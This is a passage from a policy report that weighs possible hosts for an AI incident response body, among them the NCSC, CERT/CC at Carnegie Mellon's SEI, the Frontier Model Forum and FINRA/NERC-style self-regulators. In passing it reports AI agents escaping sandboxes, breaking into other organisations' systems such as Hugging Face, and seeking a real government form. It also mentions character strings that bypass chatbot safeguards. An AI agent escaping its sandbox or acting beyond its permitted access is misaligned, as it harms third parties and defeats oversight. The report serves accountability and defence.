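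Hersman would begin with biological weapons. She argues that cyber defenders already have ways to exchange unclassified warnings, but biology has no established channel between government and AI companies. A developer that discovers its model can help with a weapon may break export control law by describing the finding to the wrong person, so staying silent can be safer. Competition law also makes companies wary of pooling information. A formal centre could decide in advance who may receive which information, and could combine anonymised data itself so that rivals need not exchange it directly.

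To prevent abuse, the proposal would bar the use of shared data for regulatory punishment or law enforcement, and the centre would have no part in collecting foreign intelligence. Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several agencies under rules that protect Americans' personal information. She leaves open which institution would house the centre.

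Developers would still gain considerable influence over the centre's budget, appointments and information, because they would help govern it, lend it staff and share some of its costs. That may be tolerable in a centre that mainly deals with hostile outsiders, since the developer and the government want to catch the same people. It would be much harder to defend in a body that has to decide whether the developer was careless in building its own sandbox. Hersman's centre would handle misuse of models by malicious actors and leave much of the work on control incidents to others.

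### The NCSC as a test of the wall

The main objection to an intelligence agency as host is that developers may not trust it. The agency can classify a report and keep its lessons from everyone else. It may also want to exploit a flaw that the report describes. The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is largely secret. Developers also have foreign customers to consider, and Hersman herself writes that trust between the companies and the government was low after the June takedown.

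Governments with intelligence-hosted centres answer that a public-facing arm can be kept separate from the rest of the agency. The NCSC is their best example. It has its own name, a London office and a chief executive who speaks in public, and it publishes warnings that anyone can use. In a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, it agreed not to pass on information from a hacked organisation without first seeking that organisation's consent. Its connection with GCHQ did not stop its chief technology officer from openly criticising another part of government, UK AISI, for the way it detected its incident in July 2026.

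However, the agreement with the regulator does not separate the NCSC from GCHQ. The NCSC is legally part of GCHQ, and its chief executive answers to GCHQ's director. The Freedom of Information Act applies to neither, so outsiders cannot check how often reports made to the public side have reached the intelligence side, or what happened to them there. A parliamentary committee with access to secret information can ask, but a developer deciding whether to report an incident has to trust that the two sides are kept separate.

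The NCSC has also worked mostly with victims. A company that criminals have just hacked wants help, and GCHQ may know who did it. A developer whose own agent has broken into someone else's system has less to gain from reporting it and more to hide. British companies' willingness to work with the NCSC is therefore only limited evidence that AI developers would cooperate, even if the wall works as GCHQ intends.

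A civilian host can receive secret intelligence without moving into a spy agency. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues this in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. She wants officials to meet regularly and produce classified assessments of the most plausible AI dangers, which she thinks requires no new agency or law. She cites the precedent of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which officials exchanged sensitive threat information with technology companies, including AI developers. An incident response body could do the same with a few cleared analysts and a secure room, if the intelligence agencies agreed in advance how quickly they would answer its questions.

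## A university research centre on the CERT/CC model

CERT/CC, the longest-serving incident response body outside government, is part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre. Carnegie Mellon University runs the SEI, and the US Defense Department provides most of its funding. Since 2023 the SEI has also had a team for AI security incidents, which the US could build on if it chose a university as host.

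### The case for a university

A developer that reports how its agent escaped reveals information that a rival, an attacker or a prosecutor could use. As Fischer and Presta point out, no US federal law clearly requires developers to report such escapes, so an American response body will hear about many of them only if developers trust it. A university has some advantages as a host. It has no competing model or security product that the information would improve. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it can't fine the developer or restrict its model. It also doesn't need early access to the developer's next model, so it has less to lose than UK AISI by publishing something the developer dislikes.

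CERT/CC has shown that it can share confidential information with competing companies. In September 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits reported to it a flaw in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The flaw let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, which was enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. CERT/CC shared the report with seven chip designers, including Apple, AMD and Nvidia, so each could check its own products before Trail of Bits published the details in January 2024. An AI incident response body would have to do something similar whenever one developer's agents escaped through a flaw that other developers' sandboxes might share.

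Vendors can't use this process to bury a flaw, because CERT/CC decides when to publish. By default it publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a fix, though it can move the date and waited about four months in the graphics case. Sharing reports confidentially before publication also creates a risk of leaks, which grows with each recipient. In 2003 someone using the name "hack4life" posted several unpublished reports that CERT/CC had shared with vendors.

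The university also has expertise in AI. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere showed that strings of apparently meaningless characters could bypass the safeguards on several companies' chatbots. One of the researchers, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board the following year. A university host would therefore need rules to keep professors with such ties off cases involving those companies.

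### From the Morris worm to CISA

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a self-copying program that infected about 6,000 computers. Two officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded the early internet, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating work at Berkeley and MIT, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). One of them, William Scherlis, then proposed a permanent "National Computer Infection Action Team". Twelve days after the worm's release, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), and they agreed to set up a team at the institute.

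DARPA (1988) announced the team in December, to serve researchers who used the internet and to be a prototype for teams in other computer communities. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the SEI's own magazine, reported that site managers in an emergency often struggled more with communication and coordination than with the technical problem. That description of the job would also suit an AI incident response body.

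DARPA could move quickly because the SEI already existed and worked for the Pentagon. The team had its basic capabilities within several months, according to *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president.

In September 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security formed a partnership with CERT/CC, called US-CERT, to warn the country about cyberattacks. CERT/CC, a university team, had already done much of this work nationally for 15 years. The department gradually took it over and later folded US-CERT into CISA, while CERT/CC went on coordinating the disclosure of software flaws. According to NAIAC, by 2023 CISA supported the CERT work and the Defense Department still sponsored the SEI.

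The published contract sums cover the whole SEI, of which CERT/CC is one part. The Pentagon renewed the contract in 2015 for $1.73 billion, according to Lynch's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense* puts the 2020 extension at up to $2.7 billion over five years. Sources differ on the value of the current contract, which began in mid-2025. ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* gives a maximum of $1.5 billion until June 2030, while HigherGov (2025), which tracks federal contracts, lists an award of $3.2 billion.

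Even the lower figure allows up to $300 million a year, and the 15-person incident desk costed earlier at $3.75 million would take little more than 1% of that. But the Air Force, which handles the contract for the Pentagon, committed only $416,000 when it made the award. Any further money arrives as agencies order specific work, so an AI incident desk would need some agency to order it every year.

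### What the sponsor controls

The SEI is a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, lets an agency sponsor an FFRDC to meet a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as effectively. A university, nonprofit or company runs the centre under an agreement with the sponsor, which lasts up to five years at a time and which they can renew indefinitely. The government doesn't have to hold a competition, and the SEI's 2025 contract had no other bidders.

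An FFRDC gets more access than a normal contractor to government and company data, including trade secrets. In return it has to act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It can't use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and it can't bid against them for ordinary federal work. These limits would reassure a developer that the SEI won't turn an incident report into a rival product. They could also cause trouble if commercial incident response firms complained that the centre was taking their business.

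Before each renewal, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre, whether someone else could do the work, and how well and cheaply the centre has performed. The head of the sponsoring agency has to approve the renewal. The sponsor also defines the centre's mission and decides how much work to order from its own budget and whether other agencies may order work too. For years Congress has limited the sponsor's freedom somewhat by capping the staff time that the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs, so a new AI team might have to displace other defence research.

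The university employs the staff and appoints the director, although the director at the time of the 2025 renewal, Paul Nielsen, was a retired Air Force general. It is less clear who controls publication. SEI papers normally carry a notice that they have been approved for public release. Requiring approval is reasonable for defence research, but waiting for it would be dangerous when a warning is urgent. A response body at the SEI would need standing permission to warn people at risk without first seeking approval.

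The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) describes its analysis in *Work with Us* as "objective and independent" and its business as "free from conflict of interest". It also tells customers that it stays close to its sponsor in Washington. The two claims are compatible because the procurement rules mainly guard against commercial conflicts. The rules do little to protect the centre from its sponsor, which enforces them.

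### The same office sponsors the SEI and designs the reporting system

The SEI's sponsor within the Pentagon is the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to PR Newswire's *U.S. Government Renews Mission for CMU's Software Engineering Institute* (2025). Emil Michael has headed that office since May 2025, according to the Pentagon. He is also designing the Super Intelligence Force's reporting system.

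The overlap could be convenient because Michael's system will need somewhere to send reports after the task force's 120 days end, and his office already has a contract with people who have handled such reports for decades. He could order the work without waiting for Congress to create an agency.

But one official would then write the reporting rules, pay the body that receives the reports and, if he were still in office, influence whether its contract continued in 2030. If his rules missed important incidents, the SEI's staff would have to criticise their sponsor to say so. Developers would have a more immediate worry, because in October Michael vowed to use tools including export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. CERT/CC's lack of power to punish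 is less reassuring if the head of its sponsoring office makes such threats. Because an FFRDC must disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the agreement would have to state whether that includes individual incident reports.

Michael has not announced that the SEI will receive the reports, and there is no public sign that he has interfered with CERT/CC. Another office or department could also take over as sponsor before a response body opened. In 2015 the sponsor was the Pentagon's acquisition office, as Lynch noted.

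The clearest evidence that defence funding can damage trust in the SEI comes from its research on Tor, the anonymity network. In 2014 SEI researchers ran computers on the network and uncovered some users' internet addresses. They planned to present a cheap method for unmasking users at the Black Hat security conference that August, but the SEI had not approved the material for release and its lawyers had the talk cancelled. The Tor Project, which maintains the software, said it had spent months trying to get details from the researchers and received only hints. The FBI obtained addresses from the SEI with a subpoena. One belonged to Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run the drug market Silk Road 2.0, and in 2016 the judge in his case confirmed both the subpoena and the Defense Department's funding of the research. The Tor Project had accused the FBI of paying the university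 at least $1 million. Carnegie Mellon replied that it complies with lawful subpoenas and receives no money for doing so, and the FBI called the accusation inaccurate. No public evidence shows such a payment. A subpoena could have reached a privately funded university too, but the Pentagon's money made it easier to believe that the researchers had been working for the police. Developers would also notice that the SEI could not keep its records from investigators.

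### The AI Security Incident Response Team

The SEI started its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023 and had it fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). The team has four parts: incident response, tools for finding flaws in AI systems, a process for managing those flaws, and a service that tracks the wider situation. It brings in network engineers, machine learning specialists and threat intelligence researchers when a case needs them.

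Accounts of the team's remit differ. Carnegie Mellon University announced that it would respond to threats and security incidents "emerging from advances in AI and machine learning", and lead research on how to handle them. Lucariello, in *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team*, writes that the systems it covers include commercial and consumer ones, and that anyone who has suffered an attack can report it. Infosecurity Magazine describes a narrower focus on systems that defence and national security organisations use. The narrower remit is closer to what the SEI's sponsor would pay for. A civilian response body would need a budget that explicitly covered everyone else.

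After about six months the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, reported that AI flaws could occur anywhere in a system and that its complexity made triage and diagnosis harder. They said the tools for finding flaws were not yet good enough. They concluded that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", so the established methods of computer security should be the starting point. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

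The most visible recent result is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting platform that SEI staff helped outside researchers to build. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, anyone can fill in a form about a flaw or an incident, and the site turns the answers into a standard, machine-readable report. The user chooses who receives it, such as the developer, a government agency, an incident database or the SEI. Reports to the SEI go into VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses to handle software flaws. Experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT review them and, where necessary, contact the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

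McIlvenny argues that reporting flaws to CERT/CC solves a problem with reporting them only to the developer. Someone who finds a flaw in one model usually can't check whether other companies' products have it too, while CERT/CC can ask all of those companies. Such a check would have been useful to OpenAI's competitors after the Hugging Face breach.

A team that specialises in software flaws would have a lot to learn about control incidents. If an agent escapes through a bug in widely used sandbox software, CERT/CC can assign the bug a number and press the software's makers for a fix. This process would suit Anthropic's visa application incident less well, because a patch would fix only part of the problem. Analysts would also want to run the model again under different conditions to find out why it looked for the real form, and UK AISI has more experience of that than CERT/CC. A university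 host would need its own access to models or an agreement with a testing institute that had it.

### An existing centre with several sponsors

In October 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee recommended that the US government set up an AI Lead Rapid Response Team inside an existing federally funded research and development centre. The team would record incidents and flaws, test models, recommend solutions and respond to threats against companies, civilian agencies and the military. The same team would handle open, restricted and classified work. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to lead a group of sponsors, with support from agencies such as the Defense and Energy Departments.

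The committee chose an FFRDC because it could exchange companies' confidential information in a trusted setting while serving a government mission. Existing centres also had staff, legal authority and funding that the team could build on. The committee's main precedent was the founding of CERT/CC. The committee's members included a dean at Carnegie Mellon, which stood to gain if the SEI got the work, although the committee said several centres could do it.

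In November 2023 the government instead announced the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, inside NIST. The proposal also had a weakness, which was that it gave the team too many duties. The team was supposed to monitor everything from deepfake videos to AI's effects on financial stability, and to help train federal employees. That might have left staff little time for urgent incidents, such as an AI agent escaping.

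Shared sponsorship is a better idea, because it would reduce the SEI's dependence on Michael's office. An FFRDC doesn't need a Pentagon sponsor. MITRE, a nonprofit, has run one for NIST since 2014, under a contract that now extends through 2029 (MITRE, 2024). Several sponsors would make it harder for one department to punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the budget. But each might wait for the others to pay, and they would all answer to the same president. FFRDC status also doesn't guarantee the money for any single programme, and MITRE's contract to run the CVE catalogue nearly lapsed in 2025.

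### Could a university pay for itself?

Without a government sponsor, a university would need money from customers or donors. Seventy-five customers paying $50,000 a year each would raise the $3.75 million that a small incident desk needs. CERT/CC tried something similar in 2001, when it joined a trade body, the Electronic Industries Alliance, to found the Internet Security Alliance, whose paying members received some warnings before the public did. For AI incidents, the early warnings would go to the wrong people. The Philadelphia police and Australia's health insurance scheme would have had no reason to subscribe before a developer's agent reached them. The university could sell training instead and keep the warnings free, but it would then need a training business big enough to support 15 responders.

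A donor could solve this with an endowment. Universities typically spend 4–5% of an endowment each year, so a permanent desk would need roughly $75–94 million. That is a large but not unusual gift for a leading American university. The endowment would not cover secure computing or a large testing staff, and the host would lose an FFRDC's privileged access to government data. Its staff would also struggle to see secret intelligence, because an organisation needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor its security clearance.

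Donations that run for a few years are riskier. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university centre that studied abuse of social media, opened in 2019 with philanthropic money. Its work on false claims about elections drew lawsuits and congressional subpoenas, which cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. By mid-2024 its founding director and most of its staff had left. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory but acknowledged that the founding grants were running out. An AI incident response body would be at least as likely to be sued, since its reports could embarrass some of the world's richest companies.

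A university could therefore probably support a small, independent team that took reports and warned victims, provided it had an endowment and a separate fund for legal costs. It probably couldn't pay for a full national service from fees and gifts. A service of that size would need public money, preferably from a civilian sponsor that doesn't help write the reporting rules.

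## An industry association funded by its members

An association of developers would have its members' logs and models from the start, without having to ask for them as a university would. Six of the largest developers already belong to such an association, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 they agreed to tell one another about dangerous flaws in their models.

### The case for letting developers run it

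After an agent escapes, its developer has most of what investigators need, including the transcripts, the model and the people who built the sandbox. Engineers at a rival can interpret this evidence faster than almost anyone else, because they run similar agents in similar sandboxes. If they learn which hole the agent used, they can search their own logs the same day, without waiting for a security clearance or negotiating access to a model.

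The Forum also already exists. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a House subcommittee that expanding channels whose users already trust one another would be faster and work better than setting up new bodies. He was referring to both the Forum's own channel and the developers' voluntary links with CAISI.

Competitors have used the Forum to agree on how to grade at least one kind of problem. In November 2026 it released a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the scale to CVSS, the score security teams give to software flaws. Executives from five of the six members, all but Meta, praised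 it in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The scale doesn't cover control incidents, but a response body would need something like it for triage.

Developers don't always understand the evidence they have. OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until that company disclosed the breach, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had the records of its own tests, but the rest of the evidence had to come from Hugging Face, which is not a Forum member.

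### Members, board and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations, although its *Our mission* says the Forum does not lobby.

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director to its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. The Forum's first tax return, which Siviq republishes, counts four of the five board members at the time as independent, although all four represented member companies. For tax purposes, independence mainly means that the Forum itself doesn't pay them.

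Meserole started in October 2023, and the Forum hired its second employee the following March. In the year to June 2024, the Forum took in $2 million, all from membership dues, and spent about $1 million. It paid outside lawyers $202,000 and paid $81,000 in salaries to staff below the executive director. Revenue rose to $3 million the next year. These totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, paid by the four founders in the first year and by all six companies in the second.

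A $3.75 million incident desk would therefore cost more than the Forum's entire income. Six members could pay for it with another $625,000 each, which would more than double their apparent dues but be a small expense for companies of their size. The Forum also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, to which the four founders and several philanthropists contributed, but that money is for research projects.

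The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale, acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, and prove that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must also support outside research and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer slightly less than a year behind the leaders could qualify. If the annual fee is $500,000, that developer would have to commit $1.5 million over the three years.

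### How the sharing agreement works

Before its members had an information-sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum passed on findings case by case. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other members. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that technical experts and lawyers then spent a year settling what members could share and how to protect them legally.

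A member that finds a problem first checks whether it falls into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats: attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern: a model's ability to do large-scale harm, for instance by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by acting autonomously.

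The agreement is voluntary, so the member then decides whether to share the information. Shared information goes only to other members, through a confidential system designed to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

Recipients may use what they learn only for certain purposes. The Forum's issue brief for the NIST workshop of May 2026 lists nine, including improving safeguards, designing tests, preparing incident response plans and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems. The list does not include warning outsiders or informing governments. The Forum's published accounts of the agreement also do not mention anonymous reporting or labels showing how widely a report may be shared.

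Members have used the system, though outsiders can't tell how much. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, says they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used this material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either research or an attack. The update reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but gives no examples or count of reports.

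One specific use came to light in April 2026. *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. All three are victims of that copying, so reporting it doesn't embarrass them, but a developer whose own agent had broken into a hospital would find it harder to tell its rivals.

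### What the Forum said at NIST's workshop

The Forum wrote the NIST workshop slides that separate information sharing from incident reporting and response. It said that it does the sharing and is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its accompanying brief leaves incident response mainly to the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams, with outside help where needed. The Forum was therefore not offering to become a response body, and its role would have to change for it to become one.

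It also advised governments to define reportable incidents precisely in their own rules and to set deadlines that leave time to investigate. It said that sharing information with other companies should not accidentally create a duty to report it to an authority, because companies would then share less. The brief recommended leaving most near misses to voluntary channels, since officials who receive too many reports may overlook the serious ones.

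GovAI, by contrast, recommends that the law require developers to report near misses. The Forum's concern about volume is reasonable, but officials could address it by asking for a short form. If reporting near misses stays voluntary, a developer may tell its rivals but no public official about an event just below the legal threshold, or it may tell nobody. The Forum's members would benefit from that arrangement, which is a reason to treat its advice with some caution.

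The brief is more convincing when it warns that a body able to receive reports may not be able to act on them. This warning also applies to the Forum.

### What banks do differently

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is the best-known industry body of this kind. Banks and other financial firms set it up in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to create such centres. It has about 5,000 members. In September 2012, when attackers were flooding large US banks' websites with traffic, FS-ISAC raised the alert level for the whole sector from "elevated" to "high". Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements the ISACs.

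FS-ISAC charges larger firms more. In the 2010s its fees ran from a few hundred dollars a year for a small bank to about $50,000 for the top tier. The Forum could easily adopt similar tiers, and would need to if it wanted small developers to join.

FS-ISAC also marks reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels common in computer security. Red information stays with the people who took part in the exchange. Amber information can go to others in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients, if they need it to protect themselves. Green information can circulate within the wider community, and anyone may see information marked clear. These labels would suit AI incidents, because a developer could mark a flaw green so that others in the community could fix it, and mark the transcript of its agent's behaviour red.

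FS-ISAC's anonymity is much harder to copy. A bank can submit a report to FS-ISAC without its name, and any of thousands of firms could have sent it. In a six-member association, each recipient has only five possible senders to consider. If the report describes an agent on a long cyber test, perhaps only two of them were running such tests that month. The log format or the model's phrasing may then identify the sender. Staff could remove those details, but engineers at other companies need some of them to find the same problem in their own systems.

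The Forum's staff could instead ask every member, including the one that reported the flaw, to check for it by Friday. Recipients would still guess that somebody had found it, but they wouldn't have a transcript to study for clues. Admitting more members would also make the sender harder to identify. Even so, an AI association would have to rely more on rules about what recipients may do with a report than on hiding who sent it.

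FS-ISAC works closely with the US government. The Treasury Department paid it about $2 million in 2003 to reach more of the financial sector, and it exchanges warnings with Treasury and homeland security officials. American banks also have to tell their regulators about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, whether or not they tell FS-ISAC. FS-ISAC can promise confidentiality because regulators can demand the facts themselves. No US federal law gives AI developers a comparable duty to report, so a similar body for AI would lack this regulatory backing.

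### Objections, and the Forum's answers

The Forum's board would give a response body little protection from the companies it examined. If staff found that a member had been careless, a director from that company would help decide their budget and whether the executive director kept the job. The Forum's first tax return also reported no whistleblower policy, which an employee would want if the board were withholding a report. If one company tried to hide something from the rest, the other five directors would have good reason to want the truth, since their own companies might have the same flaw. But all six could want the same thing, such as a narrow legal definition of an incident or silence about how often their agents escape, so outside directors would need enough seats to outvote them.

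Much of the industry is also missing from the Forum. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026, but Meserole did not list either among the Forum's members in June. If the White House communicates with the signatories through the Forum, as Faisal reported, two of the six may not be represented there.

After the Hugging Face breach, more than 30 companies formed a separate group led by Nvidia, the Open Secure AI Alliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Microsoft belongs to both groups (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*), but the Forum's limits on use would make it difficult for Microsoft to pass a warning from one to the other. The gap between the groups matters most for companies that release open-weight models, which anyone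 can download, because they can't recall a model after discovering a flaw.

The Forum responds that it started small to build trust and plans to expand. In February it announced a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Meanwhile, some members are cooperating outside the Forum. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes joint work among three of them, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the same three plan their own standards body.

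Expanding the Forum would not help most victims. The Philadelphia police could not join, because they don't build frontier models. The Forum's brief includes "affected parties" among those who take part in incident response, but leaves the response to the developer. That division of work is sensible for an association that exchanges technical information, but an AI incident response body needs its own duty to contact victims, because the developer may be slow to do so or embarrassed about the incident.

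The agreement doesn't require members to publish, either. The Forum argues that companies speak candidly only if they trust the recipients, and publishing a working jailbreak can help attackers. Developers have also disclosed incidents without the Forum requiring it. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records several that followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. But each company chose when to disclose, and Google waited until a newspaper asked. The Forum could publish how many reports it handles each year and how quickly members fix the flaws, without exposing anyone's secrets.

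### A flaw that embarrasses the company that finds it

Suppose company A, a Forum member, discovers that its agent escaped through a hole in widely used sandbox software. One of A's engineers had warned about the hole months earlier, but her managers ignored her. Two other members, B and C, use the same software, and so does D, a non-member that releases open-weight models.

A first has to decide whether the agreement covers the hole. The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are mostly attacks on a model, such as jailbreaks, while this is a flaw in the software around it. A could reasonably argue either way, although the agent's ability to escape might count as a capability of concern. Even if the agreement does cover it, A can keep quiet, and then B, C and D have to find the hole by themselves. If A decides to share it, this is what each party learns:

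| Party | What it learns | Why |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The hole, plus whatever A adds about the escape | Members receive shared information and may use it to fix their own systems |
| D | Nothing from the Forum | Only members receive reports, and warning outsiders is not a listed use |
| US government | Only what A reports separately | The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting |
| Victims and the public | Only what A tells them | The Forum describes no duty to notify or publish |

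A can leave out the engineer's warning, so B and C may fix the hole without asking whether their own managers have ignored similar warnings. The limits on use apply to recipients, so B and C can't easily tell D. A could tell D itself, but it would be volunteering an embarrassing fact to a competitor.

If A reported the hole to CERT/CC instead, CERT/CC could alert the software's maker as well as B, C and D, and would decide for itself when to publish. It couldn't make A mention the engineer's warning either.

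## A self-regulatory organisation under government supervision

A self-regulatory organisation could make company A hand over its engineer's warning. The US brokerage industry's Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) already has a similar power. Its rules require brokers to give its investigators the documents they ask for, and it can expel a firm that refuses, which ends the firm's right to deal with the public. In 2026 both the US Treasury and three leading AI developers worked on plans to copy FINRA for AI.

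### The case for supervised self-regulation

A levy required by law continues whatever the body publishes, whereas an association's members can leave and stop paying dues. A levy can also raise a lot of money. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the power grid, spends more than $100 million a year, over ten times what CAISSI was due to receive in 2026. Six developers could match that by paying about $17 million each.

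A private body can also pay salaries closer to those of the developers it oversees. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants industry to provide most of the funding for an AI standards body so that the body can afford top engineers and large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting AI's risks or judging developers' safeguards, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

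The supervising agency is meant to stop the industry from using the body to protect itself. The agency can reject a reporting rule that members have weakened, and a firm that the staff punish unfairly can appeal to it. A developer that wanted a lenient finding would have to influence the staff without the agency noticing, so this protection depends on how much the agency knows about AI.

### How NERC's rules became compulsory

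Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout left about 30 million people in the north-eastern US and Canada without power. Its rules were voluntary for almost four decades. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room. The failure spread until about 50 million people had lost power. A US–Canadian task force found that operators had broken several of NERC's rules, and its first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory.

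Congress provided for mandatory grid reliability rules in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which already regulated the interstate power business, certified NERC the following year, and the first 83 rules became binding in June 2007. AI developers' commitments are now mostly voluntary, as NERC's rules were before the 2003 blackout, but the Hugging Face breach did far less damage than the blackout and put less pressure on Congress to act.

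FERC controls NERC's rules, its levy and its penalties:

- Rules: NERC drafts a rule and industry voters approve it by a two-thirds weighted majority. FERC can then accept it or send it back, but can't rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to write a rule on a subject the industry has avoided.
- Levy: FERC approves NERC's budget every year. Companies that supply electricity pay for it in proportion to how much their customers use.
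- Penalties: NERC and its regional partners can fine a company up to about $1.5 million per violation per day. They have to notify FERC first, and the fine can't take effect for 30 days, so FERC has time to review it.

NERC uses money from fines to reduce later levies, so fining more companies doesn't increase its budget. Its trustees, apart from the chief executive, must be independent of the power industry. An AI body with such a board would be better protected from capture by its members than the Frontier Model Forum is.

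### The wall around the E-ISAC

NERC also runs the power sector's information sharing centre, the E-ISAC, which was set up in 1999, several years before NERC could punish anyone. Once NERC had that power, a utility that told the E-ISAC about a break-in might be giving evidence against itself. In 2013 NERC's board adopted a formal policy to separate the centre from enforcement. The centre's staff may not tell enforcement staff about possible rule violations they learn of through their work, and the centre has separate offices and computer systems.

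The wall keeps a utility's report to the E-ISAC away from NERC's auditors, but they can still visit the utility, ask for its logs and find the same violation themselves. This is a sensible compromise for AI too, because a developer could warn others quickly without gaining immunity for carelessness. Aviation goes further by having a separate agency, NASA, collect confidential safety reports. The E-ISAC still gets its money through NERC's budget, and its head works for NERC's chief executive, so utilities have to trust that managers who oversee both sides of the wall won't pass information across it.

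NERC also requires utilities to report some cyber incidents to the E-ISAC. The rule originally covered only incidents that had disrupted a company's work in keeping the grid reliable, and utilities reported none in 2015 or 2016. FERC concluded that the threshold was too high, and in July 2018 it ordered NERC to include attempted break-ins. Utilities must now report to both the E-ISAC and CISA, within one hour for an incident and by the end of the next day for an attempt. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness to the old rule because it defines incidents narrowly.

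The wider rule took effect in January 2021, two and a half years after FERC's order. AI developers release several generations of models in that time, so an AI body would need a way to issue temporary reporting rules within weeks and hold the full vote later.

NERC's record on publishing penalties is also a warning. In January 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity rules but withheld the name of the company, which reporters identified as Duke Energy. In 2020 NERC and FERC's staff decided to keep such cases confidential altogether, because the details could help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but the confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether NERC treats large utilities more leniently than small ones.

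### How FINRA works

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees about 3,200 firms. US law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. Large firms pay far more than small ones, but no single firm could threaten FINRA's survival by leaving.

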